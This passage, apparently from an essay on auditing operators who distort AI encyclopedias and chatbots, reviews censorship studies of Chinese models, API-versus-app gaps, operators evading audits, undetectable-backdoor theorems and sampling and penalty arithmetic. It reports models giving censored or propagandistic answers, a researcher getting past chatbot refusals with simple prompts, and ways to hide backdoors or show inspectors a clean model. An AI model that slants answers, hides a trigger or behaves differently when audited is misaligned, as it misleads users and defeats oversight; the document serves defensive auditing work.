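An auditor who has no trusted account of the dam's collapse can compare a model's answers with other models' answers instead. Arbabi and Kerschbaum turned each answer into an embedding, calculated its average distance from the other models' answers to the same question, and then averaged these distances over all the questions for each model. A model whose average is unusually high on one subject, but not on others, is worth investigating.

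They tried this with 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about American political issues. DeepSeek-R1, when run by the Chinese company DeepSeek, stood out on the Chinese subjects but not on the American ones. The American result matters because a model that simply wrote in an unusual style would have stood out on both. A copy of R1 running on Amazon's servers stood out on neither.

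Most of the other models were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that a different selection could change the result. A model that differs from the others may also be the only correct one, and models that agree may all have learned the same planted falsehood. Embeddings barely change when a number loses a zero, so an auditor of the mining articles would need to compare the models' answers claim by claim.

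Chinese models are useful for testing this approach because Chinese law openly requires companies to restrict political content, so researchers have a good idea of what to look for. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, drew 145 questions from topics that the government had censored on social media or Wikipedia and from Human Rights Watch reports. They asked nine models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, and the others less than 3%.

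Readers can easily notice refusals, so the inaccurate answers are closer to the problem of hidden distortion. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. But two of the other Chinese models were inaccurate only about 8% of the time, which is within the range of the foreign models.

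Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions as matched controls and found a much smaller difference in refusals. General weakness or caution therefore cannot explain the whole gap, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused it. The size of the control group also matters. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 646 sensitive topics with only 20 ordinary ones, so even if DeepSeek had answered all 20 fully, the true rate of suppression on ordinary topics could have been as high as 14%.

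The US government ran a similar comparison in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the outcome, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with CAISI's.

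Newer tests suggest that Chinese models differ a good deal from one another. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports on a test by the German company Aleph Alpha covering 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. Yet *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". An auditor who assumed that every Chinese model had the same slant would wrongly flag some of them.

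### Changing the language or the country

An auditor can also compare a model with itself by asking the same question in several languages. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V3.1, which repeated 5% of the Party's narratives in English and 12% in Chinese. The American models repeated 2% to 3%. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a wider gap for Moonshot AI's model, which agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

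Finding no gap between languages does not show that a model is free of distortion, because the same distortion may appear in all of them. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, with refusals or replies that followed the official line. A gap does not prove intent either, since a model may have learned from different sources in each language. Pan and Xu found that even models from outside China refused somewhat more often in Chinese.

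Changing one detail within a single language avoids some of these difficulties. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than requests about a foreign or fictional place. By contrast, the difference in average refusal rates between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included.

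Changing the country also helps distinguish censorship from general caution. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, Claude Opus 5 refused a fair number of political requests, but not to protect China. It complied with 83% of requests involving factual claims critical of China, but only 70% of those involving harmless claims.

Auditors should make all these comparisons on the product that readers use. Liu and colleagues found the difference between countries in openly released models too, although Arbabi and Kerschbaum's results for R1 might suggest that DeepSeek's restrictions exist only on its own service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier research reporting that R1's restrictions also carry over to models trained on its answers.

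### Beneficiaries nobody suspected

The main objection to working from a list of topics is that the list contains only those the auditor has thought of. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only query the model never learned of the invented study it needed to ask about. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say their method can confirm a suspicion within a chosen subject but cannot list every subject on which a model differs from other models.

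Tests of Chinese models have produced unexpected results. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. It also behaved differently from the other models on Arbabi and Kerschbaum's questions about censorship by Meta, an American company. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, describes a test in which the research project Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims. An auditor who had listed only China's interests would not have asked those questions, and would have found little wrong by asking them only in English.

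Automated searches can find topics that the auditor hasn't thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that a model refuses to discuss, without telling the search program what they were. Within 1,000 prompts, the program found 31 of the 36 topics known to be in one model's refusal training. It also found refusals in a compressed copy of a DeepSeek model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship and had found clean using its own fixed list of questions. However, a program can easily recognise a refusal on any subject. This search would miss a model that answers every question about the dam but calls the villagers agitators.

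The simplest precaution is to keep part of the budget for random checks. Suppose the auditor can read 1,500 articles. Checking 16 suspected topics at 74 articles each uses 1,184 and leaves 316 to draw at random from the whole encyclopedia. If mining is one of the suspected topics, the auditor has a 95% chance of reading an altered article. If it isn't, the random articles provide only a 6% chance. Random checks are much better at catching broader distortions. If the operator had altered 1% of the encyclopedia, the 316 random articles would include at least one altered article 96% of the time.

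The reserve is therefore weak protection against a distortion as narrow as the one about the dam, but auditors can pool their results. If ten newspapers each drew their own 316 articles, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them drew an altered mining article. The same arithmetic helps an auditor decide how many suspect topics to list. Reading 74 random articles gives a 1.5% chance of including an altered one, so another topic clearly belongs on the list if the auditor thinks there is more than about a 1.5% chance that it is the distorted one. Even if none of the random articles is altered, they show how common ordinary mistakes are in the encyclopedia's coverage of subjects that nobody suspects.

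## Do audits still work when the operator adapts to them?

Auditing a suspected topic or a random sample is useful only if the operator doesn't know what the auditor will check. An operator that learned a newspaper planned to audit mining disputes could correct the 200 articles about the dam, wait for the newspaper to report a clean result, and then restore the distortions.

### Operators who changed what auditors could see

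In late 2023, Ruwiki's site showed that its editors had cut 158,000 characters from Wikipedia's article on human rights in Russia, 205,000 from the one on freedom of speech and 71,000 from the one on censorship. Later versions hide these figures, probably because of bad publicity, according to The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia*. An auditor can still compare the articles with Wikipedia's, but without a record of the changes it is harder to tell whether Ruwiki deleted a missing passage or Wikipedia's volunteers added it later.

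Meta reportedly went further and altered the material a regulator was about to examine. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, recount a 2025 Reuters investigation into scam advertisements in Japan. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. As a result, the regulators' searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the site.

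Auditors can't always tell whether an operator has adapted on purpose. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook that was criticised because the recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. Companies change their products all the time, so a change during an audit may be a coincidence, but it makes the result unreliable either way.

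### Why auditors need answers from real users

A chatbot's operator can also treat auditors differently because they often reach the model through a different channel than ordinary users do. Researchers usually send questions through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. Most people use an app or website, where the company adds its own instructions, search tools and memory of past conversations.

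This difference caused a dispute in October 2026. The research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, used the developer interfaces of GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to ask whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (Lin, 2026) reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038. GPT declined to answer 313 times and Grok 375 times.

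OpenAI objected that the developer interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which had declined to answer the same question. The objection is fair, because the test did not show that ChatGPT was telling users to vote for Democrats. But Parikh later got around the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received largely the same recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026). If the developer interface is a poor guide to ChatGPT, a test through it that finds no bias doesn't show that ChatGPT is unbiased either.

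Even through the developer interface, every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could not read. The settings also affected the results. When Convovo switched off web search and supplied the candidates' names, Grok declined all three times in 441 of the 479 races. An auditor who had switched off search to make the results easier to repeat would have seen little of Grok's preference for Republicans.

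Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between channels in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chatbot and developer interfaces, and accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interfaces. Neither adding publicly circulated system prompts nor changing the available settings reliably closed the gap. The researchers could not confirm that both channels used exactly the same version of each model.

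The gap can also change over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate pseudo-scientific claims, one Grok model gave a claim similar scores through the developer interface and on the web in November 2025. In a later round, the same named model scored the claim at about 75 through the developer interface and mostly at zero on the web. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. None of this is evidence of manipulation, but it means that a difference between what auditors and users see would not look unusual.

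The obvious solution is to collect answers from users' own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers did this in the last days before the midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users, who installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers compared the difference between the two settings with the difference between repeated answers in the same setting. Two AI models rated the answers for partisan slant without being told which ones used memory.

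With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This effect is small, comes from a preliminary analysis, and could have arisen without anyone planning it. But a test through the developer interface could not have found it, because that test would have had no user history.

An auditor could ask a similar panel about the dam. If the chatbot slanted its answers for 5% of users, a random panel of 160 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it did so for 0.5% of users, the chance of including one would be 1 − 0.995^160, or 55%. To detect a chatbot that favoured the mine only when talking to investors, the auditor would need a panel with enough investors.

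European law may make such data easier to get. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its search function must therefore meet requirements for independent audits and data access, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Data that a company selects and hands over could still be misleading, so auditors would need to check it against some answers collected directly from users.

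### What the operator gives up to avoid detection

Evading detection usually makes a distortion less useful. An operator who expects a comparison with a reference text can avoid any statement that the reference contradicts. The mining articles would then give the correct figure of 4,000 cubic metres, but would leave out the court's finding and call the villagers agitators. The company would lose its most helpful falsehood, because readers who learned the true size of the spill might blame the company anyway. The auditor can still check which facts in the reference are missing from the articles. Emphasis also remains a signal when more obvious ones are absent. In the Princeton test, personalised answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised, with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

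The pattern of changes is harder to study if the operator hides the edit history, varies the wording and spreads the changes over many months, but slow changes may come too late for a court hearing. The operator cannot stop the errors from favouring one side without losing the benefit. In the earlier example, 27 of 32 errors favoured the company. To keep the p-value above 0.05, the operator could let at most 22 (69%) favour the company, with the other ten hurting it. The company's net advantage would fall from 22 errors to 12. If the auditor pooled several months of checks and found 128 errors, at most 75 (59%) could favour the company.

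An operator who expects an inspection of the model can put the distortion somewhere else, such as in a prompt, or give the inspectors a clean model. These changes sacrifice less than making the trigger rarer, because just as many readers still see the distortion. The auditor's main remaining evidence is how the product behaves in use, which can be compared with how the inspected model behaves. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether a service behaves like an authentic copy of the model run by the auditor. The test avoids recognisable patterns of questions, because a dishonest provider might otherwise detect it and answer with the authentic model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns of the same danger and adds that a provider might randomly mix answers from two models. In the mine example, the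 auditor would have to ask about the dam, since the two models might behave identically on everything else.

If outsiders can inspect the production process, the operator can avoid writing down anything incriminating, and may not even need to give an improper order. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers who train several models and quietly choose the one that suits them. Retraining the chosen model from its code and data would reveal nothing wrong, because nobody tampered with it. However, the developer can choose only among the slants that happened to arise, which may be slight. An auditor could ask the developer to register its selection rule in advance, then use the code and data to check whether the developer followed it. The analysis assumes that developers fear penalties enough not to falsify their documents outright.

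### What the theorems assume

Mathematical results show limits on what any audit method can achieve, but they concern simpler systems than an AI encyclopedia. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to measure the difference in approval rates between two groups. After the audit, the operator can switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the questions the auditor asked.

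Suppose that the operator's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. The difference between the groups could then still lie anywhere within a range of width

2 − (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each group's possible questions that the auditor has asked. Before the audit the width is 2, because the difference can be anything from −1 to 1. Asking a tenth of the questions about each group reduces it only to 1.8. The formula depends on how many questions the auditor asks and not on which ones, so no strategy gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the same proportions. A corollary extends this to models that can fit any set of answers of the size an audit would collect while still following a general pattern elsewhere.

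The theorem does not directly cover written text, but the reasoning carries over because a language model can be accurate on every topic that an auditor has checked and slanted on the rest. However, the theorem describes an operator who changes the model after the audit, and nobody can change an encyclopedia that an auditor has already saved. The theorem also does not account for motive. Some topics are more useful to distort than others, so an auditor who suspects mining needs 74 articles instead of 15,000.

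Garcia Bourrée and colleagues asked whether knowing some of the right answers helps an auditor. They assume the worst case, in which the operator recognises every audit question and sees them all before answering. If the operator also knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible, it can appear both fair and honest whenever at least one of those sets is fair. If the auditor's information is private, the operator has to guess how far it can depart from its real answers without making a suspicious number of errors.

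In experiments with photographs and census data, operators could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. For one task, recognising whether a person was smiling, the difference they could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew. For the other two tasks, they could still hide some difference even with audits of up to 5,000 examples. Smiling was the easiest task, so honest models made few errors, which made a dishonest one harder to disguise. This suggests that private facts will help more where the answer is clear, such as the volume of waste, than with loaded wording, on which honest writers differ.

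Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient program can find without a secret key. They prove this for any classifier when the auditor can only query the model, and for some simple types of model when the auditor can see the weights. Both results assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve.

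The proof also requires the inputs that trigger the backdoor to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use. A distortion that appears whenever someone asks about the dam doesn't meet this condition, because any auditor can write such a question without a key. The theorem is more relevant to a chatbot that favours the company only when a message contains a secret signal. Such a backdoor might help someone commit fraud but would be a poor way to mislead the public.

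Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about backdoors that attackers plant only through the labels on training examples. If such examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with access to the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too. An auditor who had collected many slanted and accurate answers could use them to work out what triggers the slant, but the theorem doesn't show how to find the first slanted answer.

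### A hundred secret checks a month

Since random sampling is hard to beat against a fully adaptable operator, it matters how well repeated samples work. Divide the encyclopedia into 10,000 topics of about 100 articles each and suppose that the operator has distorted 50 of them. Each month the auditor secretly draws 100 topics and checks them thoroughly. Each draw has a 0.5% chance of picking a distorted topic, so the chance of at least one hit is

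1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 40%.

If an auditor makes 100 new draws a month and each has a 0.5% chance of including a distortion, the chance of finding at least one within six months is 1 − 0.995^600, or 95%. If the checks catch only half of the distortions drawn, the chance per draw falls to 0.25%. The auditor then has a 22% chance of finding a distortion in a month and needs a year to reach 95%.

| Situation | One month | Six months |
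|---|---|---|
| New secret sample each month, every check works | 40% | 95% |
| New secret sample each month, half the checks work | 22% | 78% |
| The same secret list every month, every check works | 40% | 40% |
| A fixed list that the operator knows and avoids | 0% | 0% |
| New secret sample, but only two distorted topics | 2% | 11% |

Reusing a secret list adds nothing after the first month if the distorted topics stay the same. The half of distortions that the checks miss may not be random. If the checker never notices omissions and the operator knows this, the operator can distort only by omission, and the auditor will detect nothing, however many samples it draws.

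The last row describes the mining dispute, whose 200 articles fill two topics. Secret sampling defends well against an operator who sells favourable coverage to many customers, but poorly against one with a single customer.

The auditor can improve the odds by sampling likely targets more often. Suppose the auditor lists 500 suspected topics, including the two about the dam, and spends half of each month's checks on them. Each suspected topic then has a 10% chance of being checked each month, which raises the chance of finding the dam distortion to 19% in one month and 72% in six. The other 50 checks cover the remaining 9,500 topics, so distorting any topic still carries some risk for the operator.

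### When distortion stops paying

An operator may be deterred even if it would probably escape detection in any given month. Let G be its monthly gain from the distortion, P the monthly chance of detection and F the penalty. Distortion stops paying when

P × F > G.

The same condition holds if the operator continues until someone catches it, because it then collects the gain for 1/P months on average before paying the penalty.

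Suppose that each of the 50 distorted topics earns the operator $10,000 a month, or $500,000 a month for all of them. For the expected penalty to exceed that income, the penalty must be more than about $1.3 million if the chance of detection is 40%, or about $2.3 million if it is 22%. If the auditor could prove enough to justify a penalty in only one of every five detected cases, these figures would be five times as high.

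Distorting fewer topics would not necessarily help the operator. Distorting one topic earns $10,000 and has a 1% chance of detection, so a penalty of just over $1 million would deter it. But a fixed penalty of $1.1 million would not deter the operator from distorting all 50 topics, because the gain grows faster than the chance of detection. The penalty should therefore rise with the number of distorted topics that the auditor finds.

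Distortions that are both narrow and valuable are the hardest to deter. If the mining company pays $500,000 a month for the two topics about the dam and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must exceed $25 million. Checking suspected topics more often raises the chance to 19% and cuts the necessary penalty to about $2.6 million. A good list of suspected topics is therefore most useful where someone has a lot to gain.

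These calculations assume that the operator cares about money and can be made to pay. A commercial encyclopedia might also fear losing its readers' trust, but Ruwiki, which openly adapts its articles to Russian law, has little reason to fear exposure by foreign researchers. Heavy penalties also put honest operators at risk, because their ordinary errors may look deliberate. It would be safer to punish an operator for refusing to correct a proven error than for making it.

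### Making audits harder to anticipate

An auditor can secretly read published articles, but a regulator testing a chatbot may have to ask the operator for answers and so reveal the questions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the operator answer a much larger set of questions, from which the regulator uses encryption to retrieve a sample without revealing its choice. The regulator also includes some check questions to which it already knows the answers that ordinary users receive. If the operator changes m of n answers, the chance that k check questions expose it is

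1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the operator fails to recognise a check question.

In a test of 400 questions divided equally between two groups, an operator can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers. With five check questions and q at 0.8, the regulator has a 2% chance of noticing. If the regulator hides the 400 questions among 2,000, the formula in Godinot and colleagues' theorem implies that about 220 changes would give the operator a 95% chance of passing. The regulator would then have a 37% chance of noticing. In simulations with real data, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

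Random check questions help much less with a narrow distortion. If 50 of 10,000 topics are distorted, an audit set of 2,000 topics contains about ten of them. The operator could correct those ten answers for the audit and leave the other 40 distorted, and five random check questions would have only a 2% chance of exposing the distortion. The regulator should therefore choose check questions about suspected topics, using answers that real users have already received.

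Archived copies protect against an operator who corrects articles just before an audit and changes them back afterwards. They also let auditors run new tests on old text, which the operator may have adapted to the tests it knew about but can no longer revise. Because an operator might show an undistorted version of a page to a well-known archive, auditors should compare the archive's copies with pages saved by ordinary readers.

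Using several auditors makes it harder for the operator to escape by learning one auditor's plans. If three auditors each draw their own 100 topics, the chance of a hit rises to 78% a month. If the operator learns one of the lists and avoids it, the other two auditors still have about a 63% chance of a hit. The auditors should also use different checkers and references.

An auditor eventually has to publish enough for others to verify the work. Publishing last month's topics does little harm, since they don't help the operator predict a new random draw. It is riskier to reveal exactly what the checker misses or which private facts it uses, so the auditor can delay publishing those details and let another auditor examine them in confidence. To show that nobody chose the topics or methods after seeing the results, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan before starting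 and reveal the plan later.

After publishing the list of topics, the auditor should recheck them along with distorted topics it found but kept off the list. If the operator has corrected only the published topics, as Meta reportedly did with the advertisements that regulators searched for, that is evidence that the operator is responding to the audit instead of fixing the problem.
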